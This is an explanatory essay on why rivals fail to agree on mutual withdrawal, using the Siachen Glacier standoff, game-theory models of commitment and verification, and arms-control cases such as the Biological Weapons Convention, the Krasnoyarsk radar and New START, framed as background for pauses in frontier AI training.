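# Commitment and verification in mutual withdrawal from arms races, and in pauses of frontier AI training

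## Why a costly standoff can outlast both sides' wish to end it

The Siachen Glacier is 76 kilometres long and lies in the eastern Karakoram, close to where the borders of India, Pakistan and China meet. Indian and Pakistani soldiers have faced each other there since April 1984, at heights where cold, thin air and avalanches kill far more of them than gunfire does. Officials on both sides have said that the ground has little value, and they came close to agreeing to withdraw in several rounds of talks, but neither army has left.

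A *mutual withdrawal* is a deal in which two rivals both give up a position, weapon or activity that each maintains because the other does. Governments have sought such deals over territory, nuclear tests and missiles, and some people now want one over the training of the most capable AI models. Attempts often fail even when both sides would benefit. The Siachen glacier is a simple case to start with because it has no inhabitants and no resources worth fighting for.

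### A war against altitude

The quarrel arose because India and Pakistan never finished the cease-fire line they drew through Kashmir in 1949. They fixed it only up to a grid point called NJ 9842, and beyond that wrote "thence north to the glaciers". India interprets the phrase as a line along the Saltoro Range, on the glacier's western side. Pakistan draws a straight line north-east to the Karakoram Pass, which puts the glacier on Pakistan's side.

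Early in 1984 Indian intelligence reported that Pakistan was preparing to occupy the Siachen area, and on 13 April India airlifted troops to two passes on the Saltoro Range to get there first. *Demilitarization of the Siachen Conflict Zone* (Hakeem, Kanwal and colleagues, 2007) gives this account. Its two lead authors, one Pakistani and one Indian, are retired brigadiers who held commands in the region. Pakistan regards the airlift as aggression and a breach of the 1972 Simla Agreement, in which the two states promised to settle disputes without force. Since the airlift, the Indian army has held most of the heights and the Pakistani army has held posts lower down the western slopes.

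*Freezing the Fighting* (1998), a study by Ahmed and Sahni, one from Islamabad and the other from New Delhi, found that enemy fire accounted for only 3 per cent of Indian casualties by 1998. Counts of the dead are unreliable. Pakistani sources reported 100 to 160 killed in a failed Pakistani assault in September 1987, while Indian sources reported more than 250. A Financial Express motoring column, *A ride to Siachen Base Camp on the Royal Enfield Himalayan 450*, reports that over 1,200 Indian soldiers have been lost since 1984, but cites no source.

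The financial cost is even harder to estimate, because India's spending on Siachen is spread across more than a dozen budget headings, and Ahmed and Sahni judged the published totals unreliable. The difficulty of supplying the troops gives a better idea of the burden. India keeps an estimated 80 forward posts of 6 to 18 men each, and the only helicopter that can land at a post carries about 100 kilograms. A Pakistani foreign secretary once said that a piece of bread for a soldier on Siachen cost more than 450 rupees, then about ten dollars. According to Pakistani estimates, India spent five times as much as Pakistan and lost ten men for every Pakistani. These ratios come from an interested party, but it is plausible that India bore the heavier burden, since its men live higher up and depend far more on supply by air.

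### Talks that nearly worked

Lieutenant General M. L. Chibber, who planned India's 1984 operation, wrote in 1990 that Siachen was the wedge keeping India's two adversaries apart, but in December 2004 he told an interviewer that it had no strategic significance. Pakistan's foreign secretary had called the fighting "totally futile combat" in 1993. If men in such positions saw so little value in the conflict, an agreement should have been within reach, and twice it seemed to be.

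In June 1989 the two defence secretaries jointly endorsed redeploying forces and left the armies to work out the new positions. India later denied Pakistan's claim that the two had agreed on a formula. In November 1992 they reportedly agreed that both armies would leave the key passes and create a "zone of complete disengagement". Under the reported terms, neither side's territorial claim would suffer, and if one side broke its word, the other could respond by any means, including force. Pakistan then rejected India's written version. The talks lapsed in 1998 and resumed in 2004, the year after a cease-fire stopped the shooting. They deadlocked in May 2005, and a year later the press again reported that the two sides were close to a deal.

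The obstacle in 2005 was India's demand that both armies jointly mark their present positions, on a map and on the ground, before anyone moved. The Indian army argued that without such a record, nobody could later prove that Pakistani troops had moved into a post that Indian troops had vacated. Pakistan's incursion into the Kargil district in 1999 had hardened this view, and India put little trust in verbal assurances from Pakistan's president, General Musharraf.

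India wanted a signed map of its posts as a safeguard against cheating, but Pakistan refused to authenticate anything. Its negotiators feared that a signature would give legal standing to ground that, in their view, India had taken by force. They also said that old positions would stop mattering once both armies had gone. Some Indian analysts proposed that India declare its positions in its own note, without a Pakistani signature, and reserve the right to respond with force if Pakistan occupied them, but no withdrawal followed.

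### Watching the roads

The Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, brought Indian and Pakistani experts together for about a decade to study whether better technology could have replaced the map. Its studies distinguish between monitoring and verification, which people often confuse. *Monitoring* is the collection of evidence about what the other side is doing. A state can do this alone, with satellites and spies, or with the other side's cooperation, through inspections and exchanges of data. *Verification* is the judgement, from that evidence, of whether the other side is keeping to the agreement. A government has to make that judgement and answer for it, even if sensors do the monitoring.

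The lightest of the schemes came from Biringer (1998), in *Siachen Science Center*. Himal's *Siachen Science Club* describes the idea as replacing the soldiers on the glacier with scientists, backed by monitoring and inspections. Ahmed and Sahni laid out four levels of monitoring, from each country relying on its own intelligence and keeping the results to itself, to both receiving the same data from virtually identical sensors. Each step provides more assurance, but each government also needs more domestic support for it, because deeper inspection lets a recent enemy see more.

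Under the plan Hakeem and colleagues worked out, India and Pakistan would vacate posts in sight of each other at the same time. One Indian and one Pakistani helicopter would fly together over the remaining posts, and either side could ask for a landing. After the withdrawal, monitoring would move downhill to the supply roads. All Indian overland supplies pass through one base camp, and Pakistan's pass through two. At three chokepoints on the way to these camps, a magnetic sensor would detect steel and a microwave beam across the road would detect passing objects. A camera would send pictures to a monitoring station only if both tripped together, so a stray animal would not trigger it.

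Some cheating would escape notice under this design, because commercial satellite images of the time were too coarse to show a small post on the ice. The argument for tolerating this is that a handful of men on a ridge would not matter militarily and could not last without supplies, while a force large enough to matter would need trucks. Supplying such a force by air alone was probably beyond either country, and soldiers flown straight up to those heights without acclimatising would fall ill in large numbers. On its own terms, this is a strong argument that a large reoccupation of Siachen would be hard to hide.

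There is a small precedent for mutual withdrawal. In the spring of 1989 the two armies fought for the heights above the Chumik Glacier, a four-mile side valley close to Siachen. Two brigadiers met on 6 May without reaching a deal, but they agreed at a second meeting on 13 May. The withdrawal began on 21 May and was still holding in 2007. But the Chumik deal undid only that season's moves, and Pakistan kept the positions it had held there since 1986. Neither side gave up the main ridge, as India would have to do under a Siachen agreement.

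In 2026 the two armies are still in place. Republic World's *Northern Army Commander Reviews Combat Readiness in Ladakh* (2026) describes a permanent Indian presence meant as a buffer to keep Pakistani and Chinese forces from linking up. An opinion article, Fair Observer's *Why Must India Continue to Maintain Military Control of the Saltoro Ridge?* (2026), rejects Pakistan's calls for withdrawal on similar grounds. *A 'frozen conflict'* (Salah Uddin, Kaifee and Martyr, 2026) reports that relations between India and Pakistan were still tense a year after their four-day conflict of May 2025.

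These statements raise the possibility that India no longer wants to leave Siachen on any terms, in which case there is no puzzle to explain. Ahmed and Sahni had already met people in both capitals who wanted to stay. Some Indian hardliners valued Siachen for the losses it inflicted on Pakistan, and some Pakistani officers valued it because India's losses were greater. But the larger group of Indian sceptics would accept a negotiated withdrawal if they were confident that India would have enough warning to stop Pakistan from seizing the empty posts. The puzzle concerns these sceptics and the governments that kept returning to negotiations between 1986 and 2006.

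### Cost, exposure and doubt

Three elements of the Siachen case recur in arms races. The first is the cost of staying, which is high enough that both sides would be better off if both left. The second is exposure, which is what a side loses if it withdraws and the other does not. India would lose the ridge, and its soldiers would have to retake it uphill. Chibber thought it almost impossible to dislodge a force from such heights. The third is doubt about compliance, since neither government can be sure that the other will leave, or that it will stay away.

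A small table shows how these elements can trap two sides in a standoff even when each knows exactly what it wants. Each rival, A and B, either withdraws or stays. A side's payoff is T if it alone stays, C if both withdraw, R if both stay, and S if it alone withdraws. The values used here, T = 10, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, are illustrative, not measurements from the glacier.

| | B withdraws | B stays |
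|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A stays** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B withdraws, A gets 3 by withdrawing too and 10 by staying. If B stays, A gets 0 by withdrawing and 1 by staying. A therefore stays, whatever it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 1 although both would prefer 3. Neither has made a mistake or misread the other. Game theorists call any situation with this order of payoffs, T above C above R above S, a *prisoner's dilemma*.

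Trust alone therefore does not help. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B withdrawing. Staying is then worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and withdrawing is worth 3*p*, so staying is better by 1 + 6*p*. This gap grows from 1 when A is certain that B will stay to 7 when A is certain that B will withdraw, so the more A trusts B, the more A expects to gain by exploiting that trust. Perfect monitoring would change nothing in a single round of this game unless a breach also brought a penalty, for instance because the two sides meet again and the victim can retaliate before the cheat has gained much.

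If seizing what the other side gave up brings trouble as well as gain, so that T falls from 10 to 2, the standoff becomes an *assurance game*. The payoffs now rank C, T, R, S, so each side does best when both leave, and its only reason to stay is the fear of leaving alone. With these payoffs, A does better by withdrawing if it thinks B is more likely than not to withdraw (3*p* exceeds 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) when *p* is above one half). If leaving alone is much worse for A, say S = −5, A needs to be about 86 per cent sure. Good evidence that the other side is leaving can by itself end the standoff, because a side that sees the other leave no longer wants to stay.

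The table gives India and Pakistan the same payoffs, but their positions on the glacier were different. India already held the heights, so it had little more to gain by cheating on a withdrawal and a great deal to lose if Pakistan cheated. That looks like an assurance game with high exposure. Pakistan, lower down, had less to lose and, in Indian eyes, a ridge to gain. Pakistani negotiators would have described their aims differently, and they too feared that the other side would move in later. An outsider who sees both armies stay put cannot tell which of the two games they are in, because staying is a stable outcome in both.

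### Seeing a breach and stopping it

A government that doubts the other side's compliance may worry that it won't know what the other side is doing, or that it will know but be unable to act in time. The Sandia schemes address one of these worries better than the other.

Sensors on the Dansam bridge, one of the three chokepoints, would deal with the first worry because they could report a Pakistani column on the day it crossed. India would then have to get its own men back onto the ridge. According to the Financial Express, soldiers climb for 15 to 20 days to reach their posts because they must stop to acclimatise. The top of the glacier is 72 kilometres from India's base camp, while Pakistan has several shorter supply routes. Pakistani troops would also need to acclimatise, and they could not stay without supplies, so India's position would not be hopeless. How useful the warning is depends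 on the *response window*, the time in which a detected breach can still be answered effectively.

A *breakout* is a secret advance that aims at a decisive gain before the other side can answer. Secrecy uses up part of the response window, and speed can use up the rest. Two agreements with equally good monitoring can therefore differ greatly in safety, because the victim of a breach may have months to recover its position under one and only days under the other. For the same reason, the 1992 clause permitting "any means" was less reassuring than it sounds, since a right to retake a ridge is of little use to an army that doubts it can.

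A standoff that both sides would like to end can continue for four reasons, and more than one may apply at once. First, at least one side may stand to gain later by breaking a promise to stay away, and nobody can enforce that promise. This is known as a *commitment problem*. Second, inspection may reveal secrets that the inspecting side can exploit, so a government refuses to provide the evidence that would make a deal safe. Third, each side may doubt the other's intentions and remain in the standoff out of fear, although both would honour a withdrawal. Fourth, each side may still hope to come out ahead and endure the standoff for the sake of the prize. For AI, the question is whether a *pause*, meaning a halt in training models beyond an agreed level for a set time or until a condition is met, faces the same obstacles.

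## First explanation: promises cannot be enforced

No court can hold two armed rivals, such as India and Pakistan, to an agreement the way it can hold a company to a contract, so a promise to withdraw lasts only as long as both sides prefer to keep it. Agreement is still possible, since rivals have kept many deals that nobody could enforce. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell worked out when the lack of enforcement prevents agreement.

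In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagined two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly does not solve the problem, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate. Better information would not help either, because the two already understand each other perfectly.

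States are in the gunslingers' position when striking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two states has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if it attacks first and a 0.3 chance if the other does, and that war would do each side damage worth 0.15 of the prize. The advantage of going first, 0.4, exceeds the combined damage of 0.3, so in Fearon's model no division of the prize keeps both sides from attacking. Fearon doubted that many leaders have faced such an extreme case. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they put great faith in the offensive.

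The fear of surprise attack nevertheless shaped the early theory of arms control. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Thomas Schelling credited it with much of the recent change in thinking about arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for. Perkovich's *No Losers* still opens with that definition. Such cooperation requires neither friendship nor a court to enforce it. Enemies can cooperate as long as each gains more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it, and the difficulty is to keep that true after they sign.

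### A rival that will be stronger later

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of broken bargain to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. His argument is easiest to follow with numbers, which are again illustrative.

Two rivals divide something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue of a disputed province. Let δ be the weight each puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. The total value is then 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9. Either rival can go to war instead. War destroys a fifth of the value and gives the winner the rest, so certain victory would be worth 8. Rival 1 would win a war this year with probability 0.3, and a war in any later year with probability 0.7.

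1. By attacking now, rival 2 can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. Rival 1 has to offer it at least that much to keep the peace.
2. Rival 1 can hand over the whole of this year's revenue, which is 1.
3. From next year, rival 1 can get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting. It will never settle for less, so a promise to do so is empty.
4. That leaves at most 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 for rival 2 from next year on, which is worth 3.96 today.
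5. The most that rival 1 can credibly offer is therefore 4.96. Rival 2 attacks.

Both rivals know that war is wasteful. A split of 6.5 for rival 2 and 3.5 for rival 1 would be better for both than fighting now, from which rival 1 can expect only 2.4. Rival 1 would gladly promise that split today, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. If rival 1's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, it could credibly offer rival 2 6.4, and the peace would hold.

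In Powell's general form, *B* is the value of the whole stream, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the two rivals can secure by force now, and *M*₁′ is what rival 1 can secure by force next year. Bargaining fails when

δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

The left side measures how fast rival 1 is gaining power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2.

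Rival 2 need not expect rival 1 ever to attack it. Fearon points out that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly for this reason. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy there, as everybody could foresee. Fearon also saw that a rising state can address this problem by limiting or giving away some of its new strength, as nineteenth-century states sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating gains.

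A withdrawal can itself produce such a shift if what is given up is a source of power. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 as examples, and mentions mountain passes and ridges as places whose control can suddenly tip the military balance. Fearon had earlier shown that rivals can trade territory without war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. Powell found that a sudden shift can make bargaining fail, but only if it is large. If war destroys a fifth of what the rivals are fighting over, the shift in one side's chance of winning has to be about a quarter. Withdrawing in small steps is therefore safer than withdrawing all at once, provided that no single step gives up the decisive ground, as leaving the Saltoro ridge on Siachen would.

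The theory also better explains why standoffs last. Doubt about a rival's strength or resolve ought to fade with experience, and Powell cites Fearon's finding that fighters in civil wars usually understand each other well after a few years. The temptation to exploit a future advantage does not fade in the same way. India and Pakistan have had four decades to learn what the other's army can do at altitude, and neither has withdrawn.

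Powell also describes how the expense of a standoff can lead to war, even when deterrence is working. A state may prefer war if removing the threat that way costs less than deterring the enemy year after year. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

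### How long a breach can stay hidden

Rivals who will keep dealing with each other can punish a breach by ending the deal. Whether that threat is enough to deter cheating depends on how long the cheater benefits before the punishment begins, which we can calculate exactly using the payoffs in the Siachen table.

Suppose that both sides have withdrawn. A side that complies gets C every year, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A side that secretly returns gets T for *n* years, until the other finds out. The deal then ends for good and both get R a year from then on. Cheating is worth

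T(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿR/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays when C/(1 − δ) is at least as large as this sum. Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 10, C = 3 and R = 1, the right side is 7/9, or about 0.78. If δ is 0.9, a two-year delay is tolerable, because 0.9² is 0.81, but a three-year delay is not, because 0.9³ is 0.73. The discounted total is 30 for compliance, 27.1 for a two-year breach, and 34.4 for a three-year breach.

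The bound depends heavily on the payoff from cheating. If cheating yielded 4 a year instead of 10, the right side would fall to 1/3 and the deal could survive a ten-year delay. The bound also depends on patience. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, gives less weight to next year, and at δ = 0.7 even a one-year delay is too long.

All of this assumes that ending the deal returns both sides to the old standoff. Suppose instead that the breach wins a lasting advantage, so that the cheat gets W a year after discovery, where W is more than R. Compliance then requires

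C ≥ T(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿW.

The right side is an average of T and W. T is above C, so if W is at least C, the average is always above C. These rivals are then in the same position as the gunslingers, and no amount of patience can make compliance the better choice. If W is 5, cheating yields an average of more than 5 a year, while complying yields 3. Discovering the cheating after one year instead of ten does not change this. A patient government has even more reason to cheat, because it values the permanent gain more highly.

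The threat of ending the deal becomes a deterrent again only if the victim can respond before the violator's advantage becomes permanent. If a breach takes five years to produce that advantage and satellites reveal it in the second year, the victim has three years to respond. If the breach takes only one year, the same satellites reveal it too late. The length of this response window for AI is disputed.

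### After detection

The formula also assumes that the victim responds. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that governments were neglecting this point while they argued about how to detect nuclear tests. His RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (1961) brought the argument to a wider public.

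*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's reasons for pessimism about enforcement. World opinion is weak because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones and are hard to keep up. The injured government may also care more about other plans than about punishing a past violation. A violator that foresees this does not need to conceal its violation cleverly, because it can discourage the response or absorb it.

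Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. "Restorative" measures rebuild the forces that the victim would have had without the agreement. He thought them a poor deterrent, because a cheat gains if it isn't caught and ends up back where it began if it is ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). "Punitive" measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed.

Ending the deal takes from the cheat only the benefit of mutual withdrawal, the gap between C and R, which is 2 a year in the example. If the victim instead rearmed so heavily that the cheat's payoff fell to −4 a year, the formula's bound would drop from 7/9 to 7/14, and the tolerable delay would rise from two years to six. But rearming that heavily would also hurt the victim. Iklé wrote that a state that wants to deter violations must be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms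 race. A rival may doubt that any government would accept this for a treaty that has already failed.

Sometimes the victim would rather not mention the violation. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study based on declassified American documents, found that US leaders obscured breaches of nuclear agreements when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and expected publicity to lead other states to break the rules too. When they saw a chance of reversing the breach, they shared what they knew and organised punishment, so the most advanced violators were the most likely to escape exposure.

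### Germ weapons behind a civilian front

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but they did not agree to any inspections. Members could discuss problems at a conference every five years, and a state with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

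The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Firm evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

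Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. With the illustrative payoffs and δ = 0.9, the left side of the condition falls to 0.23 after fourteen years, below the required 0.78. A government would need a δ above 0.98 to meet the condition after that delay. Inspectors might have shortened the delay, but they would have had trouble interpreting what they saw. Roberts notes that the convention permits defensive research, and that the line between permitted and prohibited work in biology is unclear.

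The response was milder than any Iklé had considered adequate. Britain and the United States set up a joint process with Russia to bring it into compliance, and neither went back to making germ weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, so American restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint as a prisoner's dilemma requires. The case is strong evidence that an unverified promise does not bind a government that wants to break it, but weaker evidence that such a breach ruins the other side, because the United States could still rely on its nuclear weapons.

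### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. To keep either side from preparing a nationwide defence, it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and the two sides argued about it for years.

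Washington eventually made the radar's removal a condition of a new treaty on strategic arms. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it, and Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted that the radar had violated the earlier treaty. Perkovich counts the case as a violation that the Soviet Union corrected. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), from NIPP, an American defence policy institute, examines Iklé's question through this case and those of the Versailles treaty, Iraq and North Korea. It covers what each violator hoped to gain and what response it expected.

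This breach was about as easy to deter as a breach can be. The Soviet Union could not hide a radar the size of a large building, and the radar was useless until it worked. One radar would not have given the country a missile defence, so the United States had years to respond and could withhold something Moscow wanted instead of rearming. Even so, the Soviet Union took six years after the radar was detected to admit the breach, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and set out to improve relations with the West. American pressure probably helped, but a Soviet leader less interested in a new treaty might have kept the radar.

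### New START and the right to leave

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side and regular exchanges of data. Chayes (2021) says in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that verification has to deter the would-be violator and reassure the side that complies. New START's inspectors did both reasonably well for about nine years. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine.

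In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would stay within the numerical limits. President Putin announced the suspension in a speech, so no detection was necessary. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. This was restorative in Iklé's sense, because it denied Russia the same access that the United States had lost. It did not bring Russia back, because Russia had tied the treaty to Western support for Ukraine, and the United States was not going to trade that support for the treaty.

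In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, President Trump called for experts to work out a new treaty instead of extending the old one. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. Either side can drop such a policy at any time, and without inspections each has to rely on its own intelligence to count the other's warheads.

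New START's limits lasted almost six years longer than its inspections, most likely because each side knew that the other could also load more warheads onto its missiles. The problem was that the promise had an end date and political drawbacks, not that either side gained by cheating. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, as it did from the ABM Treaty in 2002 although Russia was complying. Withdrawing openly breaks no rule, but the other side still loses the restraint it was counting on. He adds that a party becomes interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance moves against it, as Powell's mechanism predicts.

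### If cheating is visible

The Krasnoyarsk case suggests an objection to this explanation. If each side can detect a breach and respond in time, fear of that response should keep both in compliance without a court. The lack of an enforcer also cannot explain why some agreements between great powers work and others fail, because no pair of great powers has ever had an enforcer.

The objection succeeds against the simple version of the argument, in which states fail to agree because nobody can punish them. It is weaker against Powell's version, in which the rivals see everything and the shift in power that divides them may come from economic growth that no agreement forbids. In that case there is no violation to detect. Visible cheating can be deterred only if the deal restricts what would make one side stronger and the victim can still respond after seeing the breach.

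Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, shows how much depends on that second condition. He argues that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of an arms race, because weapons accumulate and their owners can use them. In his model, each side may build one unit of arms a year and may then attack, and an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If *m* = 2 and each side has one unit, a side that builds another while its rival does not can attack and win. When each has two, one more unit gives an advantage of only three to two, which is not enough. Both therefore build up to two units and stop. If *m* = 1.5, they stop at three.

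Complete disarmament is never stable in this model, because one unit against none always wins. So rivals who could safely keep a few weapons each may be right to refuse to give up the last ones, even if each can watch the other's factories. Better monitoring lowers the stable level of weapons because it shrinks the head start a cheat can gain before its rival reacts, and a side that could watch closely enough would need few weapons as insurance.

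Lack of enforcement therefore undermines an agreement only when a breach stays hidden too long, the victim cannot reverse the advantage gained, or the victim is unwilling to bear the burden of responding. Closer monitoring would reduce the first problem and often the second. Yet governments that want an agreement often refuse inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that they refuse because inspection can expose them to attack.

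## Second explanation: inspection exposes secrets

The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, most of it not limited by any agreement. Many rivals could have kept the same balance of power more cheaply if both sides had armed less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government can dispel that fear by admitting its rival's inspectors. Inspectors can observe a weapons programme directly, unlike a leader's resolve.

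Coe and Vaynman's answer is that monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that the monitoring side can exploit. They call this the *transparency-security trade-off*. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

### Who moves when

In their model, state B might build a new weapon, and state A wants to know whether it is. The two states also divide something worth 1 each period, and δ is again the weight each state puts on the next period. Each period runs as follows.

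1. A either makes B an offer, a share of the prize for that period, or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action may be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed.
3. B accepts the offer or rejects it. If B rejects it, the game ends in conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success at once.
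5. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A never gets a false alarm.

τ depends on A's satellites and spies if B stays closed, and rises if B admits inspectors and exchanges data. Once B has the new weapon, monitoring no longer matters, and B bargains with A from a stronger position.

Without a deal, A offers B as little as B will take, B arms to get more, and A may attack or arm to prevent that. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. In a *closed deal*, A relies only on its own intelligence to check B's compliance. In an *open deal*, B cooperates with A's checks.

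### How much detection a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman write *S* for the surplus, the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict and arming. That letter already stands for the payoff of a side that withdraws alone, so the surplus is *G* here. A closed deal is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*G* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. *W* is the total value B can expect over all future periods once it has the weapon, and *V* is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then. B gives up *k* to try, and with probability λ it gains *W* − *V* one period later.

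The left side is what B risks. A can reward B's restraint with at most *G*, because A would be better off without a deal if it gave more. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since the new weapon reveals the attempt, or if the attempt fails and A notices. The chance that B loses the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose δ is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. Without a deal, A gets 12, B gets 5 and conflict destroys the other 3, so *G* is 3. With the new weapon, B would get 15, so *W* − *V* is 10. An attempt costs 0.1.

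If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, the right side is 0.85 and the left side is 0.285 + 2.565τ, so A must detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts in each period. If the probability of success is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the requirement rises to 54 per cent.

Both figures are well below certainty. At either threshold, a B that kept trying would get its weapon before A caught it about one time in three. The deal would still hold, because B would lose its reward the other two times. Verification therefore doesn't have to make cheating impossible, only not worth the risk.

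An agreement needs better detection when states can arm faster or when more is at stake. Coe and Vaynman infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more against a rival that has none. Fearon's model of arms races, in which complete disarmament is never stable, is consistent with this inference.

### How much openness a deal can bear

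When A's own intelligence falls short of the required level, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. But what the inspectors learn may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. If it improves them enough, A will prefer exploiting the information to keeping the deal. B foresees this and refuses inspection. This is again a commitment problem, but now the inspecting side is the one that cannot make a believable promise.

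An open deal therefore has to give A at least what it could get by turning on B while B is exposed. It has to give B at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming in plain view. Both are possible only if

1 + δ*W*ₐ − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where *W*ₐ is what A can expect from a conflict that begins while B is open. *W*ₐ grows with τ if better inspections also yield more military information, and this puts a ceiling on openness.

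With the numbers above and λ at 0.1, *W*ₐ may rise from 12 to about 14.1 before the deal fails. If A can detect nothing unaided, and every ten percentage points of detection shift 0.5 units of the value of a conflict from B to A, the ceiling on detection is 42 per cent. The minimum rises from 22 to 27 per cent, because A now wants a larger share for leaving B alone, and less remains to reward B. Any level of detection between 27 and 42 per cent can therefore support a deal.

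If every ten points shift 1.0 instead of 0.5, the ceiling falls to 21 per cent and the minimum rises to 35 per cent, so inspections intrusive enough to satisfy A reveal too much for B, and no deal exists. Faster arming has a similar effect. With λ at 0.2, even a shift of 0.5 per ten points leaves a ceiling of 22 per cent and a minimum of 92 per cent.

The severity of the trade-off depends on where inspectors have to go and what else they would find there. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear bomb, are large and few. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. A ban on building bombs would therefore need far more intrusive inspections, at far more sensitive sites, than a ban on making the material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge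 plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits there could have given the United States a list of targets.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection gives A no military advantage, a deal is always possible, however fast B could arm and however decisive the weapon would be. Under nearly perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating at once and could respond as effectively as it could have without a deal. Signing would therefore leave A no worse off, and it would spare both sides the expense of arming and the harm of conflict.

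The proof, in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, assumes periods so short that B makes hardly any progress before A can react. In the worked example, even certain detection would not sustain the deal if B had more than about a 31 per cent chance of success within a single period. The corollary therefore does not show that a deal would hold if B could break out faster than A could respond.

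It also assumes that signing leaves A no weaker. In a Siachen withdrawal, India would have to come down from the ridge. It would then be worse placed to answer a Pakistani advance than if it had never signed, even if it clearly saw the trucks coming. Sensors on the supply roads would have exposed few secrets that either army could use, so the trade-off does little to explain why India and Pakistan made no deal.

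### Warships and aeroplanes between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on cases including the great powers' attempts to limit conventional weapons between the world wars. In the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, the naval powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships. They discussed limits on armies and air forces too, but never agreed on any.

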